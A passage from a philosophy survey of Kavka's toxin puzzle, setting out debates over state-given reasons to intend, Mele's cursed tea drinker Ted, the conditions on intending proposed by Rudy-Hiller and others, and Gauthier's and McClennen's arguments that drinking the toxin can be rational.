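Ann seems able to decide to attend the meeting for the sake of her work, without first wishing that she intended to go and then looking for something new that makes it attractive. If so, she has a reason to intend by Persson's own test. So the claim that no benefit of having an intention can be a reason to have it seems too strong.

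However, Ann's curiosity also gives her a reason to attend the meeting. Clarke makes his examples less controversial by always giving the agent an adequate justification for the act as well. A sceptic can therefore retreat to the narrower claim that a benefit of intending can help to produce an intention only when the agent already has some reason to act. Claire meets this condition because she has reasons to see the film, but you don't meet it in the toxin puzzle because you have no reason to drink the toxin.

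Clarke's artificial version of the case makes the structure clearer. Beta offers you a million dollars for doing at noon tomorrow whichever you decide on today, raising your arm or not raising it. Alpha offers you another million just for deciding today to raise it. Otherwise, you have no reason to prefer either. The four possible outcomes are:

| | Raise your arm at noon | Do not raise it |
|---|---|---|
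| Decide today to raise it | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Decide today not to raise it | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Clarke's character Charles, who received the same offers, flipped a coin, decided not to raise his arm and collected one million dollars. Clarke thinks he was foolish, because Alpha's money was a reason to decide to raise it. Someone might object that only the two offers together favour deciding to raise your arm, and that you collect the full two million only if you go on to raise it. Clarke answers that the two together favour this decision only because Alpha's offer does, since Beta's offer is neutral between the decisions. That seems right, but Beta's offer also ensures that, once you have decided to raise your arm, you will have an excellent reason to raise it.

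Clarke extends the point to instructions. A brain researcher asks you to decide now to raise your arm tomorrow, because she wants to observe the decision. Given Beta's offer, you can easily do as she asks, and her request is a reason to decide to raise your arm but not a reason to raise it.

### Raising an arm for a million dollars

Morauta describes a case without an offer like Beta's. A billionaire promises you a million dollars if, thirty seconds from now, you intend to raise your arm thirty seconds after that. You will receive the money before it is time to raise your arm, and it can't be taken back. You have no reason to raise your arm, but doing so wouldn't harm you. Morauta is fairly sure that he could form the intention for the money, perhaps with a little psychological training, and quite sure that somebody could. He reports that some people who accept what he says about Claire are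 less convinced by this case.

The arm-raising case matters more than Claire's or Ann's because it is the only one in which the agent has no reason to do the intended act. If Morauta is right, even the sceptic's narrower claim is false, and the obstacle in the toxin case must be the day of illness or your certainty that you won't drink, not merely the lack of a reason to drink. That would fit Kavka's proviso about having substantial reasons not to act, and would explain why Hieronymi's glass of water poses no such obstacle.

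But it is hard to tell what the case shows. Raising an arm is so easy that most people would probably do it anyway, to be safe or out of fairness to the billionaire, and either motive would give them an ordinary reason to raise it. The narrower claim has to be tested on someone who has no such motive and sees no point at all in raising an arm, and it is less obvious that this person could still intend to do it and win the money.

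Morauta does not claim that every version of the toxin puzzle contains a state-given reason. If you cannot help believing that you won't drink the toxin, and nobody can intend what they believe they won't do, then you cannot intend to drink it for any reason. Premise 1 of the Explanatory Argument would then imply that the million dollars is not a reason for you to intend to drink it.

### Choosing the decision that will last

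Clarke describes Thomas Pink's view that a reason for a decision can come from how long the decision is likely to last. In one example, a stuntman named Dan must decide now whether to attempt a stunt in six months. He strongly and equally wants to avoid publicising a stunt he then doesn't attempt and attempting one he hasn't publicised. A recent accident has made him cautious, so he would currently rather not do the stunt, but he knows his caution will wear off. If he decides against the stunt, there is a real chance that he will attempt it anyway, without publicity, whereas if he decides in favour of it, he is sure to go through with it. Dan therefore decides to attempt the stunt.

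Before Dan decides, his wish to avoid a mismatch gives him a reason to make one decision rather than the other, but no reason to do either act. Once he has decided and publicised the stunt, the same wish gives him a reason to attempt it. Pink holds that all good reasons for deciding are like this. On his view, an end that justifies deciding to do something must, once you have decided, justify doing it at least as much. The prize in the toxin case fails this requirement, because deciding to drink would not make the money a reason to drink. A sceptic can easily accept Dan's case, because Dan's decision creates a reason for the act, much as a side contract would have done if the billionaire had allowed one.

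Pink defends the requirement by arguing that people make decisions about the future to ensure that they do the right thing, so if a decision is rational, the act should be too, unless new information comes in. Clarke objects that decisions also free people to think about other matters, and that this can be a reason to decide one way even if it never becomes a reason to act. Ann's wish to get on with her work is such a reason.

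Clarke is right about Ann, but her case is easy because her reasons for and against the meeting are balanced, so attending will be reasonable whatever her reason for deciding to go. Suppose instead that her dislike of meetings slightly outweighs her curiosity. Getting more work done might still make it worthwhile to decide to go. But when the meeting starts, the work will already be done, and she will have more reason to stay away than to attend. Ann would then face a version of the toxin puzzle. Pink's argument therefore supports a weaker requirement than the one he states. It requires that something justify the act when the time comes, whether or not it is the end that justified the decision. Ann meets this requirement in Clarke's version but not in the altered one.

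### Do reasons to act give rise to reasons to intend?

Sceptics and their opponents mostly agree that a reason to do something is also a reason to intend to do it. Heuer calls this the Derivative Reasons View and rejects it. Her counterexamples are people who know of good reasons to act but form no intention, and are not irrational.

Besides people who have never thought about killing anyone, she describes someone who promises to be in the office on Monday morning, forgets the promise, and is there on Monday anyway. This person has kept the promise without ever intending to keep it, and doesn't seem to have made a rational mistake. People who take the shortest route to work out of habit don't need to plan to take it. A deliberate intention would also spoil some virtues, since someone who sets out to act modestly is not being modest.

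For some acts, the intention does matter. Heuer imagines two poets on the shortlist for a professorship. One of them tells journalists about allegations of serious misconduct by her rival in order to ruin his chances. Telling them might have been right if she had had a different aim, so she has a reason not to act with this intention. But this reason does not derive from a reason against telling them.

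Most of the other reasons to intend that Heuer recognises are like Carl's reason to intend not to eat the chocolates. You have a reason to form an intention when having it would help you do what you already have reason to do. On this view, state-given reasons are possible, and they are the usual reasons for forming intentions about the future.

McHugh and Way argue against views of this kind. They hold that every reason to act is also a reason to intend, and that reasons to act are just reasons to intend. They begin by claiming that a reason to act must be one you can act on. Suppose you intend to take a book to work because your reading group meets this afternoon. If you pick up your bag without realising that the book is inside, you take the book, but not because of the reading group. To act for that reason, you must carry out an intention that you hold for that reason. You then treat the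 meeting as a reason to intend to take the book, and it is appropriate to do so. McHugh and Way conclude that the meeting is such a reason. On a view like Heuer's, it would not be a reason to intend if you were going to take the book anyway.

Heuer anticipates part of this argument. She accepts that people typically form intentions because of their reasons to act, but points out that even a defeated reason can lead someone to form an intention. Carl intends to eat the chocolates because they are delicious, yet she denies that he has any reason to intend to eat them. McHugh and Way can say that the taste is a reason to intend to eat them, but that his diet outweighs it. The forgotten promise is harder for them, unless they deny that ignoring a known reason to intend is always irrational. This dispute makes little difference to the toxin puzzle, where there is no reason to drink from which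 a reason to intend could derive. But Heuer cannot dismiss the million dollars merely because it is not a reason to drink, so she must explain in another way why you cannot intend to drink for its sake.

### Heuer's explanation

Heuer rejects the explanation that a benefit of intending is, on its own, too weak a reason to produce an intention, arguing that a million dollars is a very strong reason and that people often form intentions for inadequate reasons, as Carl does.

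Heuer's own explanation draws on John McDowell's view that an intention to do something later and the intention that guides you while you do it are the same intention at different stages. If you keep track of the time and don't forget or change your mind, your intention to catch the early train on Friday becomes the intention with which you board it. Heuer compares this to a caterpillar becoming a butterfly. In the toxin case, you know that you will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon, so you know that, if you are rational, an intention formed tonight could never reach the later stage. This is why she includes the condition that you must also have some reason for the act.

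Heuer set out to explain why forming the intention is impossible, but her argument ends with the weaker conclusion that you cannot *rationally* form it. This is close to the fault she finds in Shah. The explanation works for people who respond properly to their reasons, but it does not show that a less rational person would fail.

Her condition may also be too weak. For example, Ellie might decide to go to the cinema because her intending to go will calm Paul. Paul will have had the benefit by the time the film starts, so Ellie's only remaining reason to go will be the film itself. If she has something better to do that evening, a rational Ellie will stay away, and she can foresee this when she decides. If an intention must be able to turn into action, as McDowell's picture suggests, Ellie must expect to have sufficient reason to go when the time comes, not just some reason.

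### Which disagreements are about the word

Some philosophers think the million dollars is only a reason to want the intention or to bring it about, while others think it is a reason to intend, but of the wrong kind. McHugh and Way adopt the first, sceptical description for simplicity, and say that anyone who prefers the second can insert "right-kind" before "reasons to intend" in their thesis.

The two descriptions are easily exchanged, which suggests that this disagreement is mostly about the word "reason". Hieronymi is willing to say that the money counts in favour of the intention. Persson is not, but he remarks that his distinction seems to be the same as hers. He also concedes that in everyday speech people would call the demon's threat a reason to desire the mud. Both accept that a reward for having an attitude can justify steps to acquire it, and that finding the reward attractive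 is not the same as having the attitude.

The two sides may have little to disagree about, even though the billionaire's rules leave you no permitted way of acquiring the intention. Hieronymi discusses a similar case, suggested by the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a belief would be valuable but you have no way of bringing it about. She is inclined to say that its value justifies the belief only in the sense that you would be justified in bringing it about if you could. A sceptic could accept this without giving up anything important.

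Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the word the same way. Some are about what people are able to do, such as whether Ann can decide to attend the meeting for the sake of her work, or whether anyone can intend to raise an arm just for the money. The dispute between Heuer and the defenders of the Derivative Reasons View is also substantive, to the extent that it is about whether someone who forms no intention has made a rational mistake.

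Philosophers also disagree about whether it is irrational to intend something for a reason that is not a reason to do it. Kavka once held something like the view that it is, in an earlier paper on deterrence. Morauta argues against this view with the example of Emily, who somehow intends to drink the toxin because of the prize, while believing that she ought not to drink it. Morauta agrees that Emily is irrational, but only because her intention conflicts with her belief about what she ought to do, and it would conflict whatever her reason for intending. If Gauthier persuaded her that drinking would be rational, the conflict would disappear, and on Morauta's view it would not be irrational for her to intend to drink because of the prize.

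## Whether you can intend what you have no reason to do

Morauta's Emily intends to drink the toxin while believing that she ought not to. Philosophers who write that nobody "can" intend to drink it do not always make clear whether they mean that someone like Emily is impossible or merely irrational. Rudy-Hiller separates two kinds of limit on intending. A metaphysical limit is a condition that a state of mind must meet to be an intention at all. A rational limit is a condition for forming an intention rationally, and someone might have the intention without meeting it, for instance through hypnosis.

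If the limit on what you can intend is only rational, a sufficiently confused person could still form the intention and win the million dollars, whereas a metaphysical limit would make this impossible for anyone. Kavka seems to mean a metaphysical limit, since he uses the case to explain what intentions are. His billionaire's ban on hypnotists suggests that somebody could have the intention, but a hypnotist might produce it by changing your beliefs about tomorrow, and an intention formed with those new beliefs might not violate any limit. Nearly all the limits that philosophers have proposed concern beliefs of this kind.

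### Needing a reason for the act

As Rudy-Hiller restates it, Kavka's principle is that you cannot intend to do something if you believe you will have no normative reason to do it when the time comes. Hieronymi and Shah hold the stricter view that only reasons for an act can lead you to intend it. Kavka's principle allows Ann to decide, for the sake of her work, to attend her meeting, because her curiosity gives her a reason to attend.

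Rudy-Hiller thinks that weak-willed and perverse intentions already count against the principle. A student has a weak-willed intention if she plans on Monday to go out drinking on Friday, though she is convinced that she should stay in because she has an exam on Saturday. A perverse intention is an intention to do something because it is bad, such as wrecking a neighbour's garden out of spite.

The student is a poor counterexample because she will enjoy the evening, which gives her some reason to go, and the principle requires only some reason. The spiteful neighbour is a better one if a reason has to justify the act. But Kavka describes reasons to act as features of an act or its consequences that the agent values, and someone who wrecks a garden out of spite presumably values the damage. To refute the principle as Kavka meant it, we need someone who intends an act despite seeing nothing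 to value in it or its consequences.

Buckwalter and Turri (2024), in *Toxic intentions*, report three experiments, based on the puzzle, on how people use the word "intend". They conclude that the ordinary concept of intention does not require a reason for the act, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that this requirement is part of what "intend" means. Their results also suggest that people regard intentions as being as voluntary as decisions. The experiments don't show that anybody could win the money, because being willing to say that someone intends to drink the toxin is different from being able to form the intention yourself.

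### Ted's curse

Mele tries to describe someone who could win the prize. His tea drinker, Fred, intends to drink the toxin although he has no reason to drink it, but he will drink it without realising. This case is compatible with a narrower version of Kavka's principle, on which you need a reason for the act whenever your intention would lead you to do it intentionally. Mele answers the narrower version with the case of Fred's brother, Ted.

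Whenever there was a liquid toxin nearby, Ted drank it. At first he mistook toxins for water or iced tea. When he became more careful, he started sleepwalking and drank them while dreaming of harmless drinks. Eventually he discovered that an evil genius was determined to make him drink every non-fatal liquid toxin near him, and would not let him get rid of one except by drinking it. The genius cared only that Ted drank the toxins, and would leave him alone if he knew that Ted was going to drink them intentionally.

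The billionaire, who knows nothing about this, makes Ted the usual offer. Ted thinks he may as well intend to drink the toxin and collect a million dollars, since he is going to drink it anyway. But then he starts to worry, because as a student he learned from the work of Donald Davidson and Alvin Goldman that people act intentionally only if they act for a reason. He will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow, so it seems he is bound to drink it unintentionally, as usual. It is hard to see how he could intend to do something, in the ordinary way, while he is sure that his intention will have no effect.

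Ted then remembers his sister Wilma, whose intentions last until she either carries them out or deliberately gives them up. He realises that his own intentions are the same. His reasoning then goes roughly as follows:

1. I will drink the toxin tomorrow whatever I intend tonight. All that depends on me is whether I drink it intentionally.
2. I don't mind which. Drinking it intentionally is no worse than drinking it unintentionally.
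3. If I form the intention tonight, it will last until I carry it out or deliberately give it up.
4. I will deliberately give it up only if I have a reason to.
5. I will have no reason to, because giving it up would not spare me the illness.
6. So the intention will still be there tomorrow, and I will act on it, as I do with my other intentions to do easy things.
7. So I can expect to drink the toxin intentionally, and nothing prevents me from forming the intention for the sake of the million dollars.

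Ted decides to drink the toxin, mixed into a milk shake, in his kitchen at 12:01 the next afternoon, and he goes to bed sure that he has won the prize.

Wilma could not reason in this way because she has no curse. After collecting the money, she would have an excellent reason to give up the intention, and she would know this at midnight. To win, Ted therefore needs both very stable intentions and no way to escape the toxin.

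### Whether Ted can really do it

One objection to step 5 is that the illness gives Ted a reason not to drink, and so a reason to give up the intention. Mele replies with the case of Sam, who would win a million dollars if he swam the English Channel, starting immediately. Sam can't swim and knows it. There is no prize for trying, so he has no reason to try, and Mele infers that he has no reason to swim the Channel either. Similarly, Ted cannot avoid drinking the toxin, so he has no reason not to drink it. Even people who think Sam has a reason to swim the Channel should agree that he has no reason to intend to, since the intention could only lead to a failed attempt. On either view, it would be pointless for Ted to give up his intention.

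Step 4 faces a difficulty, because giving up an intention is something Ted would do intentionally. If he can drink a toxin intentionally without a reason, it seems he could also give up his intention without one. Mele replies that acting intentionally without a reason is rare, and that people do it only when they are convinced that they will do the thing whatever they intend. Ted is convinced of this about drinking the toxin but not about giving up his intention, so he would give it up only if he had a reason to.

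Alan Donagan and others hold that you can intend something only if you think it is open to you to do otherwise. Mele points out that it is open to Ted whether he drinks intentionally or unintentionally. Rudy-Hiller supports this with a more realistic case. Laura has Tourette syndrome, and her urge to swear gets worse during boring philosophy talks. Stuck in one, she can tell that within a minute she will start swearing unintentionally. She decides to start at once, perhaps to gain a sense of control or to end the talk. Her case shows that you can intend something you regard as inevitable, but not that you can intend something without a reason, because she has reasons for swearing now.

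Ted's two options, drinking intentionally and drinking unintentionally, are equally worthless to him, so he has no reason to take either. Mele thinks the prize can still settle which one he picks, and compares him to people who toss a coin to pick between two equally good options. To pick an option is to form an intention to take it, and the coin can settle which option they pick without being a reason for taking it. The comparison is imperfect because those people have some reason to take either option.

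The milk shake is a flaw in Mele's story, because if Ted can improve the taste only by drinking the toxin deliberately, he has a reason to drink it deliberately, and step 2 is false. Mele could leave the milk shake out. Ted's intention would make a difference to what happens, because with it he will drink the toxin himself, and without it the genius will have to step in. It would also guide him in the usual way, by getting him to the kitchen at the right time. A sceptic may still feel that Ted only predicts that he will drink and is resigned to it, but it is hard to say what he lacks that a person with an intention has.

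If Ted can form the intention, Kavka's principle is not a metaphysical limit. Mele argues that it is not a rational limit either, because at midnight Ted has an excellent reason to intend to drink and little or no reason not to. Mele finds it most striking that Ted appears to do something intentionally without a reason, which Davidson held to be logically impossible.

Mele defends using so strange a case on the grounds that an account of what intentions are has to cover every possible person who has them, not just ordinary people. He adds a less outlandish parallel, which Kavka suggested to him. A president is convinced that the country's forces would retaliate against a nuclear attack whatever orders he gave. He also believes that intending to retaliate, and making this known, would help to deter an attack. He might form the intention for the sake of deterrence, just as Ted forms his for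 the money.

### Believing that you will not do it

Ted expects to drink the toxin and you don't, so several philosophers have looked for the limit on what we can intend in what we believe we will do. Some hold that intending to do something is, or involves, believing that you will do it. Semerani (2024), in *The Toxin Puzzle and Its Implications for a Theory of Intention*, counts this among the standard explanations of the puzzle and finds it unsatisfactory.

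A more modest condition is that you cannot intend to do something while believing that you probably won't do it. Mele has defended this condition elsewhere, and it would explain why you can't win the money. But Rudy-Hiller notes that Elizabeth Anscombe and Richard Holton have suggested that people can intend what they fully believe they will not do. A prisoner might intend to reveal nothing under torture while being sure that he will eventually talk.

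The prisoner at least expects to try to stay silent. Mele explains the toxin puzzle with a weaker condition that allows for people like him, namely that you cannot intend to do something while convinced that you will not even try to do it. Most people who are convinced that they will have no reason to drink the toxin are also convinced that they won't try, and this second conviction prevents the intention. Ted has the first conviction without the second. Mele makes an exception for unconscious intentions of the kind Freud described, which might exist alongside a conscious conviction that you will never act on them. These won't help you win, though, because you have no idea how to form one.

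Mele's condition works best if we take it to be about a conviction that would survive your making the decision, because beliefs about what you will do usually follow from your intentions. Before you choose between tea and coffee, you don't yet believe that you will try to drink the coffee, and once you choose it, you do. Intending to drink the toxin wouldn't change your belief about tomorrow in this way, because you can see at midnight that you would give up the intention as soon as the money arrived. Your conviction that you won't try to drink the toxin would therefore survive the decision, whereas Ted has no such conviction to begin with.

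Philosophers who use the condition disagree about whether it is metaphysical or only rational. Mele takes it to be metaphysical, which is plausible. If a friend told you he was going to the gym tomorrow but was certain he wouldn't even try to get there, you would conclude that he wished he were going, not that he intended to go. Still, Rudy-Hiller, who doesn't reject the condition, leaves open whether someone could intend to do something while fully believing that he won't even try.

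### Needing a motive

Rudy-Hiller thinks Mele's condition holds in these cases only because of a deeper one. He proposes that you cannot intend to do something if you believe that, when the time comes, you will have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally. On this account, you are sure you won't try to drink the toxin because you can see that you will have no motivating reason to drink it. Ted can see that he will have such a reason, so he isn't sure that he won't try.

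The argument for the principle starts from the fact that when you form an intention, you are at least dimly aware that you will have to carry it out yourself, and that until then you can keep asking whether it still makes sense. So you need to be able to notice when an act would make no sense to you. Rudy-Hiller uses weak-willed and perverse intentions mainly to argue that "making sense" here cannot mean being justified. The student planning her night out knows that it is a bad idea, and the spiteful neighbour may not think that wrecking the garden is justified, but both know what will move them. We look for this kind of explanation when we ask about a murderer's motive, which can make the crime intelligible without excusing it.

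The requirement is only that you not believe you will have no motive to act. You can meet it without having a motive in mind when you decide, or while finding your own motives baffling, as addicts sometimes do.

Ted doesn't want to drink the toxin for its own sake, and he won't get anything by drinking it. Rudy-Hiller argues that Ted will drink it because he intends to and has no reason to change his mind. A motive normally consists of a desire and a belief. In Ted's case, Rudy-Hiller says, the intention takes the place of the desire, and the belief is that the stuff in front of him is the toxin. Rudy-Hiller thinks ordinary people also sometimes act this way, out of sheer wilfulness, merely because they have decided to.

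Rudy-Hiller argues that Ted's curse and his unusually persistent intentions can't fully explain his drinking without a motive. If they could, Ted could only predict that he would drink, and could not intend to. In Rudy-Hiller's view, these peculiarities make the intention possible but aren't what moves Ted to drink. He compares them to an application that blocks access to email for hours at a time. Myrna, an academic who checks her email every five minutes, installs it. The application lets her form reliable intentions about deadlines, but it isn't her reason for meeting them.

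But Myrna has good reasons to meet her deadlines, whereas the question about Ted is whether he has any motive at all. In reply, Rudy-Hiller assumes that whatever someone intends must have a motive behind it, and then concludes that the intention is the motive because no other candidate is left. A reader who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept it.

Mele had already concluded that Ted's intention could not be a reason for drinking. If someone asks why you turned on your computer and you answer "because I intended to", they learn that it wasn't an accident, but they don't learn your reason, which might have been to show your daughter how it works. Mele allows that an intention to do something for its own sake, such as doing what is right, may be a reason for doing it, but Ted's intention is not like that.

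Rudy-Hiller answers that such denials concern normative reasons, whereas he means motivating ones. That reply does not fit Mele's example, which is about the reason for which someone acted. Mele also says that he uses "reasons" for psychological states. If Ted's intention were a reason in that sense, Ted could foresee it at midnight, so he would no longer meet the condition that he be convinced he will have no reason to drink, and he would lose the money.

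Examples of wilful people don't help much either. If someone walks home through a storm because he said he would, he usually cares about not backing down, which is an ordinary motive. Mele notes that people heroically committed to honouring their intentions would have a reason to drink the toxin, and so could not win under his rules. Ted has no such commitment, and calling his intention a motive seems to add nothing to the statement that he will drink the toxin intentionally.

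The claim that the need for a motive is more basic than Mele's condition also has a problem. Ted's intention can be his motive tomorrow only if it lasts until tomorrow. If you could form the intention and keep it, you would have the same motive. So the difference between you and Ted is still that he can expect to do what he intends, which is close to Mele's condition.

A small change to the toxin separates the two conditions. Suppose it tastes faintly of honey, which you love. You now have a motive that could explain your drinking it, and even a slight reason to drink it. But a moment of honey is not worth a day of pain, so you are as certain as before that you won't drink, and the million dollars seems no easier to win. Mele's condition explains this, but Rudy-Hiller's condition and Kavka's principle do not. Rudy-Hiller could require a motive strong enough to get you to drink, but then believing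 that you will lack such a motive would hardly differ from believing that you won't try.

### Semerani's question

In 2024 Semerani adopted the condition about trying as a better answer to the puzzle than its rivals. In a talk the following year, Semerani argued that the puzzle raises a further question that nobody had properly addressed, namely why people can't intend something for a state-given reason when they have reasons against doing it. The question arises because people can intend to do things they have reasons against doing, as Heuer's Carl does when he eats his chocolates. They also seem able to intend something for a state-given reason when they have no particular reason to do it, as in Morauta's case of raising an arm for a million dollars.

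Kavka's proviso about substantial reasons not to act describes this pattern but does not explain it. The view that state-given reasons are never reasons to intend offers an explanation but does not fit the pattern, because it implies that the intention is impossible in the arm-raising case as well.

The condition about trying offers at least part of an answer. Once the billionaire has paid you for intending to raise your arm, you have no reason not to raise it, and people tend to stick to their plans unless they have some reason to drop them. You can therefore form the intention without being convinced that you will abandon it. In the toxin case, you can foresee an excellent reason to abandon it. Carl's chocolates will be just as delicious when he eats them as when he decides to, so the temptation that produces his intention can also lead him to eat them. The million dollars will no longer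 tempt you by the afternoon, when it is time to drink the toxin.

This answer suggests that Semerani's question needs a qualification. Clarke's Ann has a reason not to attend her meeting, but she can still decide to attend partly for the sake of her work, because her curiosity balances her dislike and she will have no reason to change her mind. The difficulty seems to arise when the reasons against an act outweigh the reasons for it and you expect to act on the stronger reasons.

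The difficulty may also be a matter of degree. Suppose a toxin caused only a second of bitterness. You would have a reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it, but you might not be sure you would refuse, since you might drink it out of habit after planning to. If so, you could perhaps form the intention to drink it to get the money. If people found this as hard as intending to drink Kavka's toxin, uncertainty about whether they would go through with it could not fully explain the difficulty.

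### The forgetful tea drinker

Fred's case is a problem for Mele's condition as well as Kavka's principle. Fred is sure that tomorrow he won't try to drink toxin, because by then he will only be trying to drink tea. He meets Mele's condition only if trying to drink what is in the cup counts as trying to drink the toxin. Mele avoids the problem in his final diagnosis by setting aside people who arrange to do something unintentionally.

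Rudy-Hiller's principle rules Fred out more clearly, since Fred knows he will have no motive for drinking toxin intentionally. Rudy-Hiller does not discuss Fred, but he sets aside a similar case, in which Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the sirens without jumping overboard. Ulysses's arrangement controls what happens later, and his staying on board then will not be an intentional act.

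One could say of Fred what Persson said of someone who hires a hypnotist, that tonight he intends to make himself drink the toxin but does not intend to drink it. The description suits Fred because, once he has put the toxin in his tea, he doesn't need to remember any plan to drink it. If this description is correct, Fred is no longer a counterexample to Kavka's principle, and the case against the principle depends on Ted.

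The table shows what each principle implies about an ordinary person, Ted and Fred. The last row gives Mele's own verdicts for comparison.

| You cannot intend an act if you believe that... | Ordinary person | Ted | Fred |
|---|---|---|---|
| you will have no normative reason to do it | Cannot intend to drink | Cannot | Cannot |
| you probably will not do it | Cannot | Can | Can |
| you will not even try to do it | Cannot | Can | Can, if trying to drink the tea counts as trying to drink the toxin |
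| you will have no motive that could explain your doing it intentionally | Cannot | Can, if his intention counts as a motive | Cannot |
| *Verdict for comparison* | Cannot | Can | Can |

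## Whether it can be rational to drink the toxin

Ordinary people seem unable to win the million dollars because they expect not to drink the toxin, since drinking it looks irrational. Gauthier and McClennen deny that drinking the toxin is irrational.

The argument depends on what Bratman calls the linking principle, which holds that it is rational to form an intention through deliberation only if you expect that carrying it out will be rational. Someone who accepts the principle and thinks that drinking is irrational must give up the money. Gauthier also accepts it, but thinks that a theory of rationality that costs you a million dollars must be wrong to call drinking irrational.

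The view that it can be rational to drink the toxin requires what Levy calls the Rational Action Principle. It holds that if it is rational to intend to do something in certain circumstances, and those circumstances arise, then it is rational to do it, whatever you prefer by then. Drinking the toxin would then be rational because intending to drink it was, whereas normally an intention is rational because the intended act is.

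### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier begins with an aim, which is that your life go as well as possible by the measure of whatever you care about. On the usual view, you serve this aim by choosing, on each occasion, the act that will make your life go best from then on. Gauthier objects that people who always deliberate like this do worse than they need to. A farmer who will gain nothing by returning a neighbour's help cannot sincerely assure the neighbour that he will return it, so he harvests his crops alone. Gauthier therefore uses the aim to judge ways of deliberating, and judges acts by the deliberation that selects them. Applied to the toxin, the argument is:

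1. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating would select it.
2. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go at least as well as any other way would.
3. Its effects include the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects.
4. If your way of deliberating will lead you to drink the toxin tomorrow, you can intend tonight to drink it.
5. You will then end up with $990,000, while someone who deliberates in the usual way ends up with nothing.
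6. So it is rational to deliberate in a way that selects drinking, and drinking is rational.

Step 3 is the unusual one. If we judged a way of deliberating only by the acts it selects, the usual way would be hard to fault, since it always picks the best available act.

Defenders of the usual view often compare acts with beliefs. A belief is true or false however you arrived at it, so a belief can benefit you and still be false. In the same way, they say, an act is or isn't the best one available, and a way of deliberating that leads you to choose a worse act is faulty even if it makes you rich. Gauthier denies that acts have such an independent standard. On his view, whether an act is rational depends entirely on whether good deliberation selects it, and deliberation is good if it serves your aim.

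Gauthier also tries to make drinking seem less mad. Suppose the billionaire would accept as proof of your intention that you spent the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth connected to the toxin by a timed lock. Most people would think a million dollars well worth a bad night and a day's illness. But then, Gauthier argues, it must be rational simply to make up your mind to drink, which earns the same money without the bad night. This supports making up your mind, if you can, more than it supports drinking, because the person on the couch has no choice to make in the morning, whereas you will still have to choose whether to drink and will gain nothing by doing so.

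### Gauthier's test

Gauthier does not think that you should carry out every intention. To say which ones you should, he calls an act intentionally compatible with your earlier acts if you could have done each of them intentionally while consciously intending to do this one. Suppose you buy a ticket to Boston, meaning to use it. Staying at home is intentionally compatible with having bought the ticket, because you could have bought it while intending to stay at home. Not drinking the toxin is incompatible with having formed the intention to drink it, because you could not have formed that intention while intending not to drink.

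A rule that you must always keep your commitments would be too strict. Gauthier imagines promising to meet someone tomorrow come what may, having forgotten that he needs the time to prepare for a very important interview. If the meeting hardly matters, he should break the promise. He therefore proposes that you should keep a commitment if you expect your life to go at least as well when you choose the best act compatible with it as it would have gone if you had never made a commitment of that kind. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and you should do whatever is best from now on.

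With the illness priced at $10,000, the test gives these results:

| Situation in the afternoon | If you drink | If you had never intended to | What you should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 has arrived | $990,000 | $0 | Drink |
| $10,000 has arrived | $0 | $0 | Drink |
| $5,000 has arrived | −$5,000 | $0 | Drop the commitment and do not drink |
| The money has failed to arrive | −$10,000 | $0 | Drop the commitment and do not drink |

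Once you have received a prize worth M, you should therefore drink if M is at least as large as T, the amount that avoiding the illness is worth to you. If $5,000 is less than T and you had somehow come to intend to drink for that sum, you could keep the money and not drink. You cannot plan to exploit this, because at midnight you would foresee dropping the commitment, and so you could not form it.

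Under the test, the larger the prize, the more suffering you must accept for no further benefit. If you had received a million dollars, you would have to drink even a toxin that you would pay $999,000 to avoid. Yet a person who has received $5,000 and a person who has received a million both have their money safe, and drinking will only make them ill. Gauthier would answer that their positions differ because only the second has gained from the whole course of action. His critics deny that this past gain has any bearing on what to do now.

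The last row of the table reflects a change in Gauthier's thinking. MacIntosh (2013) explains in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that Gauthier held in 1984 that an act is rational if intending it was a good bet. Suppose that one payment in ten never arrives. Intending to drink, and drinking whatever happens, is then worth $890,000 on average. On the 1984 theory, you should drink even after finding that the money is missing. Gauthier later rejected this theory, largely because of what it implied about carrying out threats that had failed. On his 1994 theory, you should not drink if the money is missing.

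But then you can foresee at midnight that you will drink only if you have been paid. If the billionaire insists on an unconditional intention, you cannot form it, although it is worth $890,000. Gauthier accepts this kind of limit but softens it by allowing intentions to belong to policies. Someone who receives such an offer every month could judge a policy of drinking by whether it leaves her better off than never having had it. She could then rationally drink even after a missing payment, because the policy would still have left her far better off.

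### McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen defends a similar position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguishes three kinds of chooser. Myopic choosers adopt whatever plan looks best at the moment, without asking whether they will stick to it. Sophisticated choosers predict what they will want later and reject any plan they will not want to carry out. McClennen traces the distinction between these two to an article by the economist Robert Strotz. He adds resolute choosers, who follow through on the plan that was best when they adopted it, even when another act would now be better.

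In these terms, as Levy notes, Kavka's point is that you cannot stay myopic tonight, because you cannot help thinking about tomorrow afternoon. A sophisticated chooser sees that she will not drink, so she gets nothing unless she can bind herself with a side contract. A resolute chooser adopts the plan of intending to drink and then drinking, carries it out, and finishes with $990,000. She needs no side contract, so even where the rules allow one, she saves its cost.

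Resoluteness can mean a skill, like willpower, that enables someone to do what she has planned. Critics can agree that this skill is worth having and still think it irrational to use it to drink the toxin. Resoluteness can also refer to a claim about reasons, that having adopted the best plan justifies carrying it out. On this reading, McClennen, like Gauthier, has to explain why someone still has reason to follow a plan after it has produced all its benefits. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both for the connection they draw between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. Bratman also rejects Gauthier's account, though he thinks there is sometimes good reason to keep a plan when another act looks better.

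### Whether an intention can create a reason to carry it out

If intending to do something gave you a reason to do it, you could create a reason for any act, however silly, by deciding to do it. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection. Gauthier's test partly answers it. If you decide for no reason to smash your own window, you gain nothing from the decision, so it does not oblige you to smash the window.

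Levy applies the objection even to useful intentions. The million dollars justifies only the intention that wins it, and this justification cannot transfer to drinking the toxin, which wins nothing.

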